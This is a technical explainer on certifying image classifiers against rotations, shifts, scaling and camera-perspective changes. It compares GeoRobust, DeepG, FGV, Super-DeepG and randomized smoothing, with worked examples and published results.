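The 775-point grid that Engstrom and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has steps of 2° and 1.5 pixels. If L were 0.3 per degree and 0.4 per pixel, the margin at every grid point would have to exceed 0.9 to prove robustness. The margin is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so this grid could prove robustness only for pictures that the network classifies with near certainty at every point.

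### What a loose constant costs

If a constant L is valid, so is any larger number, but a larger L requires more tests. The next table assumes a lowest tested margin of 0.35 and a range of ±30°, with or without shifts of up to 3 pixels. The tester divides each parameter's range into equal parts and tests the middle of each part.

| Constants used | Tests for rotation | Tests for rotation and shifts |
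|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per degree, 0.4 per pixel | 26 | 9,438 |
| Ten times as large | 258 | 8.2 million |
| A hundred times as large | 2,572 | 8.2 billion |

Proven constants for neural networks are often loose. The usual method bounds how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs, then multiplies these bounds. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is about a million, even if no pair of real inputs makes all 20 layers double it. Finding the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks.

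The amount a picture changes with the angle is easier to limit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, prove that bilinear interpolation changes a pixel by at most its full brightness range for each pixel of horizontal or vertical movement. Over a CIFAR-10 picture, these limits add up to a change of at most about 17 per degree, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Even if the network's margin changed by at most 1 per unit of this distance, L would be 17 per degree. Proving robustness for rotations within ±30° with a lowest margin of 0.35 would then take 1,458 tests instead of 26. Real pictures are mostly smoother than this calculation assumes, so many of the extra tests are unnecessary, but the tester can't skip them without a tighter limit.

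### How GeoRobust searches without a known constant

Wang and colleagues built GeoRobust, a program that looks for the transformation with the lowest margin and needs only the network's scores. It works as follows:

1. Rescale the range so that every parameter has length 1, and run the network at the centre, which is the unmodified picture.
2. Test two more points along each parameter, a third of the range away from the centre on either side.
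3. Cut the range into boxes so that each tested point is the centre of one box. The points with the lowest margins get the largest boxes.
4. Choose promising boxes and divide their longest sides into thirds in the same way.
5. Repeat step 4 until the budget runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size.

For rotations within ±20°, the first three tests are at 0° and ±13.3°. If the program then divides the box around 13.3°, the next two are at 8.9° and 17.8°.

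A box is promising if the margin is low at its centre, or if the box is large enough that the margin could be low elsewhere in it. Suppose box A extends 6.7° on either side of its centre, where the margin is 0.5. Boxes B and C each extend 2.2° on either side, with margins of 0.3 and 0.4 at their centres. If L were 0.02 per degree, the margin could fall to 0.37 in A and 0.26 in B, so B would be the better choice. If L were 0.1, it could fall to −0.17 in A but only to 0.08 in B, so A would be better. GeoRobust's search method, DIRECT, works without a value for L, so it divides both. It leaves C for later because B is the same size and has a lower margin. GeoRobust can also divide boxes like C in the same round, since a graphics card can test many pictures at once.

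DIRECT always divides at least one of the largest boxes. Without a minimum box size, it would therefore get arbitrarily close to every point in the range and to the lowest margin. Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found is above the true minimum by less than

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n},$$

where K is the Lipschitz constant on the rescaled range. With four parameters and 150 rounds, the limit they used on ImageNet, this comes to 0.29K. A margin that can change by 0.3 per degree over a 40° range already makes K at least 12, so the guaranteed gap would be about 3.4, far too large to prove anything about probabilities. The real gap is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show this.

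### Why its "verified" pictures lack a proof

GeoRobust calls a picture verified if its estimate of the lowest possible margin is positive. To get this estimate, it takes the lowest tested margin and subtracts the largest fall that could occur within the same box. Bounding that fall requires a valid L, but GeoRobust uses the steepest slope it has measured between tested points, which can't exceed the smallest valid L and may be far below it. Any error in this estimate of L therefore makes networks look more robust than they are.

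Suppose the earlier network, which fails only between 17.0° and 17.1°, has a margin of 0.6 at all other angles, and the margin drops to −0.2 in the middle of this band. Dividing a range of ±20° into thirds five times produces tests 0.165° apart, and the two nearest to the band are at 16.95° and 17.12°. Every tested margin is 0.6, so every measured slope is zero, although the true L is 16 per degree. GeoRobust would therefore report a lowest margin of 0.6 for a picture on which the network fails.

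The estimate also covers only the box with the lowest tested margin. A larger box with a somewhat higher margin at its centre could contain a lower minimum, so even with a valid L, a proof would have to check every box. Wang and colleagues state that the chosen box must contain the true minimum, but the program doesn't establish that it does. Their general claim of provable guarantees therefore applies to a search that runs long enough, and the pictures verified after a limited search don't count towards certified accuracy.

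Balunović and colleagues use a similar search with a proven limit on the slope, and they check every box. They apply the search to the brightness of single pixels. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* do the same. The next section explains how such limits lead to a certificate.

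### GeoRobust on ImageNet

GeoRobust searches efficiently. Wang and colleagues compared it with random sampling and grid search on ResNet50, an ImageNet network with 74% accuracy on unmodified test images. They allowed rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and changes in size of up to 10%.

| Transformations | GeoRobust, "verified" | Random draws | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% | 58% | 58% |
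| Rotation and shifts | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling and shifts | 57% | 60% | 57% |
| All three | 46% | 49% | 46% |

With all three transformations, GeoRobust needed about 1,300 network runs and 4.5 seconds per picture. The grid used 100,000 runs and took over four minutes. The 8,000 random draws left accuracy three percentage points above the grid's result, so at least 3% of the pictures had a failure that the worst-of-8,000 attack missed.

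However, the columns measure different things. The last two show attacked accuracy, while the GeoRobust column counts only pictures whose estimated lowest margin is positive, so it can leave out a picture even if the search found no failure. GeoRobust's 46% for rotation and shifts could mean that the search found failures between the grid points or that the estimated margin was too low for some pictures.

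A second experiment reports attacked accuracy and the "verified" share separately for 18 ImageNet networks, with all three transformations combined.

| Network | Unmodified | Attacked by GeoRobust | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 73.6% | 28.2% | 24.2% |
| Inception v3, noise-trained | 75.0% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| ResNet50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
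| ResNet152 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Swin (transformer) | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT, large (transformer) | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The attacked accuracies give little support to the paper's conclusion that deeper networks are more robust. ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152, which are named for their number of layers, have attacked accuracies within half a point of each other. Only the "verified" share rises clearly from 50 to 101 layers, and that share depends on the estimated slopes. The paper also reports that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust, but Swin has over three times as many parameters as ResNet50 and was much less accurate under attack.

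### What a worst-of-k attack would need

A worst-of-k attack also produces a list of tested points, and a tester who saves all the margins could apply the same rule to them, but only with a valid L. Without one, the model could still fail between the k points even if the margins at all of them are large.

Random points are also a poor choice for a proof because they leave uneven gaps. If L is 0.3 per degree, 100 evenly spaced angles between −30° and 30° prove robustness when every margin exceeds 0.09. With 100 random angles, the largest gap is about 3.1° on average, and the margins at the two ends of a gap that wide must average more than 0.46.

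## Proving robustness by bounding every transformed image

Proven limits on how fast a whole network's margin can change are usually too loose to be useful, but a single pixel's brightness is much easier to bound because it depends on the angle through a short formula. Deterministic verifiers therefore work in two stages. They first compute an enclosure, a simple set containing every image that the transformation range can produce. They then bound the network's scores for all images in the enclosure and issue a certificate if the true class always scores highest.

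### Pictures that no transformation produces

The simplest enclosure, the interval enclosure, gives each pixel a lowest and a highest possible brightness. Suppose a white line, one pixel wide on a black background, moves right by s pixels, with s between 0 and 1. Pixel A, which the line leaves, has brightness 1 − s, and pixel B, which it enters, has brightness s. Both brightnesses range from 0 to 1, so the enclosure also contains an image in which both pixels are black, even though no shift in the range makes the line disappear.

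If the network's margin is A + B − 0.5, it equals 0.5 for every real shift. The enclosure determines whether a verifier can prove that the margin is positive.

| Enclosure | Lowest possible margin | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, whole range at once | −0.50 | no |
| Intervals, two splits | 0.00 | no |
| Intervals, three splits | 0.17 | yes |
| Straight lines in s, whole range at once | 0.50 | yes |

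The verifier cuts the range into smaller pieces, called splits. It must find a proof for every split, but each split needs a smaller enclosure. Straight lines work without splitting because they encode that A falls by exactly as much as B rises.

Interval bounds can even include brightness values higher than any in the original image. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 3 × 3 pixel image scaled up or down by up to 2%. Its brightest pixel is 0.62, and bilinear interpolation only averages pixels, so no result can be brighter. The interval calculation nevertheless gives that pixel an upper bound of 0.63, because it uses the maximum of each interpolation weight separately, and those maximums add up to more than 1.

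The second stage adds more impossible cases. Suppose a neuron computes 2A − 3B + 0.5, with A between 0.6 and 0.8 and B between 0.1 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest A with the highest B for the lower bound, and the highest A with the lowest B for the upper bound, which gives a range of 1.1 to 1.8. Most of the networks in this section then apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The verifier repeats these steps layer by layer until it reaches the scores.

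More precise verifiers, such as DeepPoly and CROWN, carry straight-line bounds through the network instead of intervals. A straight line can't match ReLU exactly where the input range includes the bend at 0. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3. At z = 0 the line allows an output of 0.75, but the real output is 0. These errors accumulate over the layers.

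At the end, the verifier has a lower bound on the true class's score and an upper bound on every other score. It certifies the picture if

$$\min_{j\ne y}\bigl(\underline{f}_y-\overline{f}_j\bigr) > 0,$$

where y is the true class, $\underline{f}_y$ is the lower bound on its score and $\overline{f}_j$ is the upper bound on the score of class j. If the result is zero or negative, the case remains undecided. The network may fail on a real transformation, or only on pictures that no transformation produces.

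Results from Batten and colleagues show that this happens in practice. For the second stage, they used VENUS, a verifier that, given enough time, either proves the network correct throughout the enclosure or finds a picture in it that the network misclassifies. For shearing (slanting the picture) on a two-layer MNIST network, VENUS proved 20% of 50 pictures robust with one type of enclosure and found counterexamples for the other 80%. With a tighter enclosure, the figures were 26% and 74%. If both runs used the same 50 pictures, at least three of the first run's counterexamples were pictures that no allowed shear could produce.

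### DeepG's line for a single pixel

DeepG, a system by Balunović and colleagues, bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the transformation parameters. They illustrate this with the digit pixel from the opening section, where the angle φ ranges from 0 to π/4 radians (45°).

DeepG first proposes a line. It draws random angles, five in this case, and computes the pixel's brightness at each. It then finds the line that stays at or below all five values with the smallest average gap. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. The solution is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and last samples.

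| Angle φ | Brightness | Provisional line | Gap | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The provisional line isn't yet a valid lower bound. At φ = 0 it equals 1.07, which is brighter than pure white (1), so it is at least 0.07 too high there. Sampling missed this because the smallest of the five sampled angles was 0.1.

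**Step 2 is to bound the worst violation.** DeepG searches the whole range of angles for the one where the line exceeds the real brightness by the most. It cuts the range into pieces and computes the violation at the centre of each. As with the margin in the previous section, the violation anywhere in a piece of width w is at most the violation at its centre plus Lw/2, where L is a proven limit on how fast the violation changes with the angle. DeepG gets L by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of the rotation and interpolation formulas.

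The search always splits the piece with the highest bound. It drops a piece once its bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the largest violation found so far. Suppose that violation is 0.08 and ε is 0.02, so DeepG drops any piece whose bound is 0.10 or less. A piece 0.1 radians wide has a violation of 0.03 at its centre, and L is 2 per radian. Its bound is 0.03 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.13, so DeepG halves it. If the violations at the two new centres are 0.04 and 0.02, the halves have bounds of 0.09 and 0.07, and DeepG can drop both.

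**Step 3: lower the line.** In the published example, the search returns a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. Subtracting only 0.08 from 1.07 would give 0.99, but the paper prints 0.97 − 0.90φ. The difference is the tolerance. The search guarantees only that the true maximum lies between 0.08 and 0.10, so a safe correction has to subtract both numbers:

$$1.07 - 0.08 - 0.02 = 0.97.$$

(The paper's pseudocode returns a value that already includes the tolerance, while the text adds it afterwards. The printed example follows the text.)

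The random samples therefore determine only a candidate line, which the Lipschitz search corrects to make it a sound bound. An unlucky set of angles would make the correction larger and the enclosure looser, but would never produce a false certificate.

DeepG repeats the three steps for the upper line and for every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so each split requires 6,144 lines. DeepPoly then propagates these lines through the network.

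### What the lines gain and cost

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with intervals and with an intermediate method that builds linear bounds for one arithmetic operation at a time.

| Transformation | Intervals | Lines built operation by operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling of up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing of up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

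The intermediate method also uses straight lines, but it loses some precision at every addition and multiplication. DeepG fits its lines to the finished brightness curve, so its first stage loses precision only once.

The fit doesn't need to be perfect. For rotations of up to 2° with scaling of up to 5%, 54.8% of the pictures were certified using 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised this to 96.5% and added only a tenth of a second. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, the share rose to just 98.2%, while the time rose from 1.2 to 46.1 seconds.

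For larger networks, the second stage takes most of the time. Balunović and colleagues certified two CIFAR-10 networks for rotations of up to 2°. Computing the lines took 25 seconds on average, but the verifier took 528 seconds per picture for ResNet-Tiny, which has 312,000 neurons, and 1,652 seconds for ResNet-18, which has 558,000. Of the pictures that each network classified correctly without rotation, the verifier certified 91.1% for ResNet-Tiny and 82.2% for ResNet-18. ResNet-18 classified only 40.2% of unrotated pictures correctly, so its certified share of all pictures was roughly 33%.

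In 2019, a reviewer of the DeepG paper suggested that the method could save work by using looser linear bounds and splitting the parameter range further when a proof failed. Balunović and colleagues preferred tight bounds because the network verifier was the slow part and had to run again for every extra split. Later systems with fast verifiers on graphics cards made many small splits practical.

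### Interval verification with many small splits

Yang and colleagues returned to intervals and made up for their imprecision with speed. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) exploits the fact that the interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the size of the picture, but not on its content. It works as follows:

1. For each pixel of the new picture, compute the interval of original positions from which its brightness could come.
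2. Compute an interval for the weight of every original pixel. Typically more than 99% of these weights are zero, so store only the others.
3. Multiply the stored weights by the pixel values of a whole batch of pictures and add up the results.
4. Carry the resulting intervals through the network.

Steps 1 and 2 run once per split for the whole batch, and a graphics card can process all pixels in parallel. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, certification took 0.00045 seconds per image, compared with 19.12 seconds for DeepG. This speed-up, about 42,600 times, was the largest. The smallest was 60 times, for combined scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changes on CIFAR-10. The comparisons used differently trained networks, so each result reflects a verifier together with its preferred training method.

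Intervals need much smaller splits than straight lines do. On a smooth part of the brightness curve, halving a split halves the width of the interval but reduces the gap between two well-fitted lines to about a quarter. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, FGV used splits of 0.0002°, or 100,000 per picture. Cohen and colleagues later reached the same certified accuracy on that network, about 63%, with straight lines and 1,600 splits. Both methods took about a second per picture.

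### Training a network for its verifier

A network can be robust and still be hard to verify, because small interval errors grow as they pass through its layers. Yang and colleagues' certified training penalises this growth. For each training picture x, their method draws a random transformation θ, places a small split around it and minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell\bigl(f(x_\theta),y\bigr) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\bigl(\hat f(\text{split around }\theta),y\bigr).$$

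Here x_θ is the transformed image, f gives the network's ordinary scores, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The worst-case scores, f̂, consist of the lower bound for the true class and the upper bounds for all other classes.

For example, suppose a network with two classes gives a transformed cat picture a score of 3.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog". The network classifies the picture correctly, with a loss of 0.20. Over the surrounding split, the verifier can only prove that the "cat" score is at least 2 and the "dog" score at most 3. These worst-case scores favour "dog" and give a loss of 1.31. With κ = 0.5, the combined loss is 0.76, so training still pushes the network towards scores that the verifier can bound more tightly.

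Training starts with κ = 1 and splits of zero width, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and widens the splits. Sampling one split per image avoids checking the whole range in every training step.

Yang and colleagues compared four training methods with the same interval verifier. In the table, "unmodified" means accuracy on the original test pictures.

| Training | MNIST, shifts ±2 pixels: unmodified | certified | CIFAR-10, rotation ±10°: unmodified | certified |
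|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly transformed pictures | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| The same, plus adversarial pixel noise | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| The same, plus intervals for pixel noise | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| Certified geometric training | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.2 points on MNIST and 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, compared with random transformations alone. The method that used intervals for general pixel noise lowered it by 21.5 points on CIFAR-10 and still gave a lower certified accuracy. Its intervals had the same width for every pixel, while the intervals for a small rotation are wide near sharp edges and narrow elsewhere.

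The zeros in the table show only that this verifier can't prove anything about networks whose training ignored it.

The width of the training splits controls the trade-off between certified and ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 2° and shearing of up to 2%, wider splits raised certified accuracy from 45.6% to 51.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 73.5% to 69.8%. The widest splits lowered ordinary accuracy further, to 66.6%, and certified accuracy also fell, to 50.8%, because an image that the network misclassifies can't receive a certificate.

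Accuracy was much lower on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. A wide residual network classified 32.2% of the unmodified pictures correctly, and FGV certified 17.4% for rotations of up to 5°.

The method also works for networks that return a number. Yang and colleagues trained one to predict a car's steering angle from a camera picture and allowed rotations of up to 2°. After ordinary training, the certified range of steering angles was 180° wide, which covers every possible answer. Certified training reduced it to 5.43° on average. The average error on unmodified pictures was also lower after certified training (5.36°) than after ordinary training (6.07°), although dropout, a common method against overfitting, reduced it further (4.85°).

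### Several lines for each bound

Batten and colleagues made the enclosure tighter without adding splits. They use several lower lines and several upper lines instead of one of each. The pixel's brightness must stay above all the lower lines and below all the upper ones.

DeepG's pixel shows why this helps. The best single upper line for its samples is 1.02 − 0.25φ, which allows a brightness of 0.845 at φ = 0.7, where the real value is 0.44. Fitting one line to each half of the range, as Batten and colleagues do, gives 0.99 − 0.10φ and 1.665 − 1.75φ. The second line lowers the limit at φ = 0.7 to 0.44, and the average gap at the five samples falls from 0.105 to 0.006. These figures leave out the Lipschitz correction, which the method still has to add. A second lower line wouldn't help here, because the brightness curve bends downwards and one line already follows the underside of the samples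 as closely as possible.

Both lines apply to the whole range, so the verifier runs only once. With splits, it would have to run once for each half.

On a small convolutional network for MNIST, using two lines instead of one raised the share of images certified from 20% to 48% for rotation, from 18% to 50% for shearing, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. Each test used 50 images with a time limit of 30 minutes per image, and the average time was still between 17 and 28 minutes. On a six-layer network, VENUS certified at most one of the 50 images for any transformation.

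The advantage of double lines over single lines is much smaller when the range is already split. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 2° with shearing of up to 2%, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. With the stronger VENUS verifier, single lines certified 65.0% and double lines 66.0%, so almost all of the improvement over DeepG came from the verifier.

### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues kept DeepG's straight lines but replaced the slow calculations behind them. Their system, Super-DeepG, rests on two changes.

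The first concerns the provisional line. The best lower line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise DeepG could raise it and shrink every gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the touching point. The line must not rise above any other sample, which restricts its slope to an interval, and the best slope is always at one end of that interval. For DeepG's pixel, trying the sample at φ = 0.1 gives slopes of −0.10, −0.20, −0.48 and −0.90 towards the other four. Only the last keeps the line from rising above any of them, so Super-DeepG finds the same slope as DeepG without solving a linear program. A graphics card can do these calculations for all pixels at once.

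The second change concerns the violation. DeepG decides after each step which piece to cut next, so the steps must run one after another. Super-DeepG lays a regular mesh over each split, tests all its points in a single pass and uses a proven slope limit to cover the gaps between them. To keep the error within a tolerance ε on a split of width w, the number of mesh cells N must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{Lw}{2\varepsilon}.$$

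For MNIST rotations, L was 29 per radian. With splits of 1° and a tolerance of 0.001, about 250 cells were enough.

Cohen and colleagues' largest speed-up was for MNIST rotations with splits of 1°, where the time fell from 210.72 to 0.40 seconds per image, a factor of 526, with the same certified accuracy. Some of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG can't use a graphics card and ran on an ordinary processor.

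DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 65% of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for rotations of up to 10°, and the network classified 74% correctly without rotation. With the same settings, DeepG took 2,389.70 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.58. Reducing the number of samples from 1,000 to 10 lowered Super-DeepG's time to 1.90 seconds without losing any certificates.

FGV did poorly on that network, which had no certified training. Smaller splits raised FGV's result from 6% to 23%, but it then stopped improving, even with splits 0.000002° wide, which took 443 seconds per picture. In exact arithmetic, small enough splits should certify any picture whose lowest margin is positive. The plateau may come from rounding, since these splits are close to the smallest differences that standard single-precision numbers can represent.

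Super-DeepG also certified a Tiny ImageNet network with no geometric training. The network classified 59% of 100 unmodified pictures correctly. For rotations of up to 5°, Super-DeepG certified 18% in 3.73 seconds per picture, using splits of 0.02°. FGV reached 10% before it ran out of memory. Super-DeepG certified 36% for changes in size of up to 2% and 48% for shearing of up to 2%.

The 18% is close to the 17.4% that Yang and colleagues achieved with certified training, but the ordinary accuracy was 59% here and 32.2% for their network. A more precise verifier can therefore avoid much of the loss in ordinary accuracy that comes with certified training. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the 18%, measured on 100 pictures, has a standard error of about four points.

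### Changes of camera position

When a camera turns to the side, perspective moves and stretches different parts of the picture by different amounts, so rotating a flat picture models the change poorly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, published in May 2026, extends the piecewise linear method to these perspective changes. A homography is the mapping between two camera views of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway.

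Turning the camera sideways is called yaw. Let c be the horizontal centre of the picture, f the camera's focal length in pixels and ψ the yaw angle. The pixel at horizontal position u then takes its brightness from the original position

$$u_0 = c + f\tan(\alpha+\psi), \qquad \tan\alpha = \frac{u-c}{f}.$$

With f = 40 and a yaw of 5°, the pixel at the centre takes its value from a point 3.5 pixels to its right. A pixel 15 pixels to the right of the centre takes its value from a point 4.1 pixels further right, and vertical distances there change by about 4%. This formula holds for scenes of any depth because the camera only turns. If the camera moves to a new place, the mapping is exact only for a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view.

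The method needs a limit on how fast each pixel's brightness can change. For yaw, the formula fails where α + ψ reaches 90°, because the tangent grows without bound. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* puts these critical yaw angles between 72° and 90° for its test images, far outside the ranges it certifies. Within those ranges, the steepest change occurs at one of a few known angles, so the verifier can calculate a valid limit exactly.

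The certified share varied greatly with how the camera moved. For a roll of up to 5°, which rotates the picture, it was 61% on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10. For a yaw of up to 5°, it was 25% and 7%. For a sideways move of up to a nominal metre, which only shears the picture in this set-up, it was 73% and 83%.

On MNIST, the certified share for yaw fell as the range widened, from 76% at 1° to 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. The tests used a single enclosure for each range, although the paper describes splitting as the usual remedy for wide ranges. The drop therefore reflects the growing enclosure as well as any real failures.

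How the image's edges were filled had a smaller effect. For CIFAR-10 and a yaw of up to 2.5°, the verifier certified 34% of images when the edges were filled with black and 42% when they were mirrored.

A case study tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible during a landing approach. The network had no robustness training. The verifier certified 16% of the images for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. These shares are too low to serve as evidence of safety, whether the cause is a network that isn't robust or a loose enclosure of the transformed images.

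Two related works start from a three-dimensional model of the scene. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds every picture that a camera could take from an uncertain position and direction, in scenes made of soft, coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. It bounds only the pictures, so a separate verifier has to check the network. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses enclosures to certify an estimate of the camera's position and direction. It bounds the pictures of a known target over all six parameters, three for position and three for direction.

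### Ranges and networks still out of reach

None of these methods has certified the range that Engstrom and colleagues attacked, which combines rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to 3 pixels. The main obstacle is the number of splits, because the splits for each parameter multiply. At 0.0002° per split, rotations within ±30° need 300,000 splits. Splitting horizontal and vertical shifts within ±3 pixels into steps of 0.05 pixels multiplies this by 14,400, for a total of 4.3 billion. At the speed that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, FGV would take five to six hours per image.

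Super-DeepG needs fewer splits, but its mesh also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If 250 cells are enough for one parameter, the same spacing requires 62,500 cells for two and 15.6 million for three, for every pixel in every split. In its published two-parameter test, which covered MNIST shifts of up to 1 pixel in each direction, it certified 98% of the images in 1.34 seconds each.

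On CIFAR-10, networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons have been certified for rotations of up to 2°, and smaller networks have been certified for up to 10°. On Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy was below 20% at 5°. The traffic-sign networks in the camera study received no certificates, although verification took almost an hour and a half on average.

These works report no certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs or for vision transformers. A typical 224 × 224 ImageNet input has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the networks that process it are usually much larger than those in this section. Guarantees at that scale have so far come from probabilistic methods, which certify a classifier that votes over many random versions of its input.

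## Guarantees for classifiers that vote over random transformations

These probabilistic guarantees come from randomized smoothing. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier rotates it by many random angles, runs an ordinary network on each version and returns the most common label.

Let f be the base network and T_β(x) the picture x rotated by β, where β comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is then

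$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\bigl(f(T_\beta(x)) = c\bigr).$$

A certificate requires a proof that no allowed rotation changes the class that wins the vote. Voting can also serve as a defence without a certificate, as the next section describes.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning label's probability and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Fischer and colleagues extended a 2019 theorem by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter from pixel noise to transformations. The theorem assumes that rotating a picture by γ and then by β gives exactly the same picture as rotating it once by β + γ. If so, the winner stays the same for every rotation smaller than

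$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 20° and the network answers "cat" for 900 of 1,000 random rotations of a photograph. The true probability could be slightly below 0.9. The Clopper–Pearson method, which computes exact confidence bounds for counts, gives p_A = 0.876 with 99% confidence. All other labels together then have a probability of at most 0.124, which we can use as p_B. The radius is

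$$r = 10^\circ \times (1.155 + 1.155) = 23.1^\circ.$$

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this version makes the confidence level easier to control but is useless when p_A is 0.5 or less. It can also give a smaller radius than necessary. The slides for the TSS paper by Li, Weber and colleagues, *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, give the example of a picture with probabilities of 0.80 for "panda", 0.15 for "monkey" and 0.05 for "cat". The full formula gives a radius of 0.94σ, and the simplified one gives 0.84σ.

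The number of votes also limits the radius. At 99% confidence, even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most 1.35σ with 50 votes, 2.00σ with 200 and 3.31σ with 10,000. A larger σ helps only if the network still recognises the picture at wider angles. With σ = 20°, almost a third of the random rotations exceed 20° and about 5% exceed 40°.

### Why random votes support a worst-case claim

A worst-of-k attack can miss a single angle at which the classifier fails, but one such angle hardly affects a vote over many random angles. The result of the vote depends on the share of random angles that give each label, which sampling estimates well. The theorem then limits how much rotating the picture can change this share.

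Rotating the picture by γ moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to γ. The network's answer at each total angle z stays the same, but the weight of that angle changes by the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{\gamma z}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\gamma^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a positive γ, this factor grows with z. The worst case therefore has all the wrong outputs at the largest angles, where they gain the most weight. In our example, the network would output "cat" at every angle below 23.1° and another label at every angle above it. After a rotation by γ, the share of votes for "cat" would be Φ(1.155 − γ/20°). Any other arrangement with the same initial share leaves "cat" with at least as many votes.

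| Rotation of the picture | Lowest possible share for "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0° | 87.6% |
| 10° | 74.4% |
| 20° | 56.2% |
| 23.1° | 50.0% |
| 30° | 36.5% |

"Cat" may still win at 30°, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The earlier network fails only between 17.0° and 17.1°. With σ = 20°, rotations in that band account for at most 0.2% of the votes, wherever the bell curve is centred. If the theorem's assumption holds, the smoothed classifier is therefore correct after every rotation, including 17.05°. The network alone still fails at 17.05°, so the certificate is valid only for a system that takes the vote.

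### Two rotations are not one

Real rotations violate the theorem's assumption because each one interpolates the pixels again. In an example from Li and colleagues, two rotations by 15° don't produce the same picture as one by 30°. The first rotation can also remove content from the corners. This matters because the smoothed classifier takes a picture the attacker has already rotated and rotates it again for each vote.

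Fischer and colleagues tested what happens if one ignores this problem. They calculated the radius for 30 images from each of five datasets and tried random rotations within it. They found rotations that broke the supposed guarantee for 14 of the CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image, and one image from a clothing dataset. They found none for the MNIST or traffic sign images.

Retraining with a circular mask that hides the corners reduced the number of violations on CIFAR-10 to 10. The remaining violations disappeared when Fischer and colleagues replaced each pair of successive rotations with a single rotation by the total angle, which is good evidence that interpolating twice caused them.

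### A second vote to absorb the error

The difference between rotating twice and rotating once is the interpolation error:

$$\epsilon(\beta,\gamma,x) = T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x).$$

Its size is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If this size never exceeds a number E, the theorem still holds for a classifier whose label doesn't change under any pixel change of size at most E.

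Fischer and colleagues obtain such a classifier by nesting a second vote inside the first. For each random rotation, they make many copies of the rotated image, add random noise to the pixels of each copy, and take a vote over the network's predictions. The original theorem for pixel noise gives a certified radius for this inner vote. If the radius is smaller than E, they count the rotation as misclassified.

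The inner vote has to be nearly unanimous. On ImageNet, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and E was 1.2, Φ⁻¹(p_A) had to be at least 2.4, so the winning label needed a probability of at least 99.2%. On CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.25 and E = 0.77, it needed 99.9%. Fischer and colleagues therefore name the base network's resistance to pixel noise as the main limit of their method.

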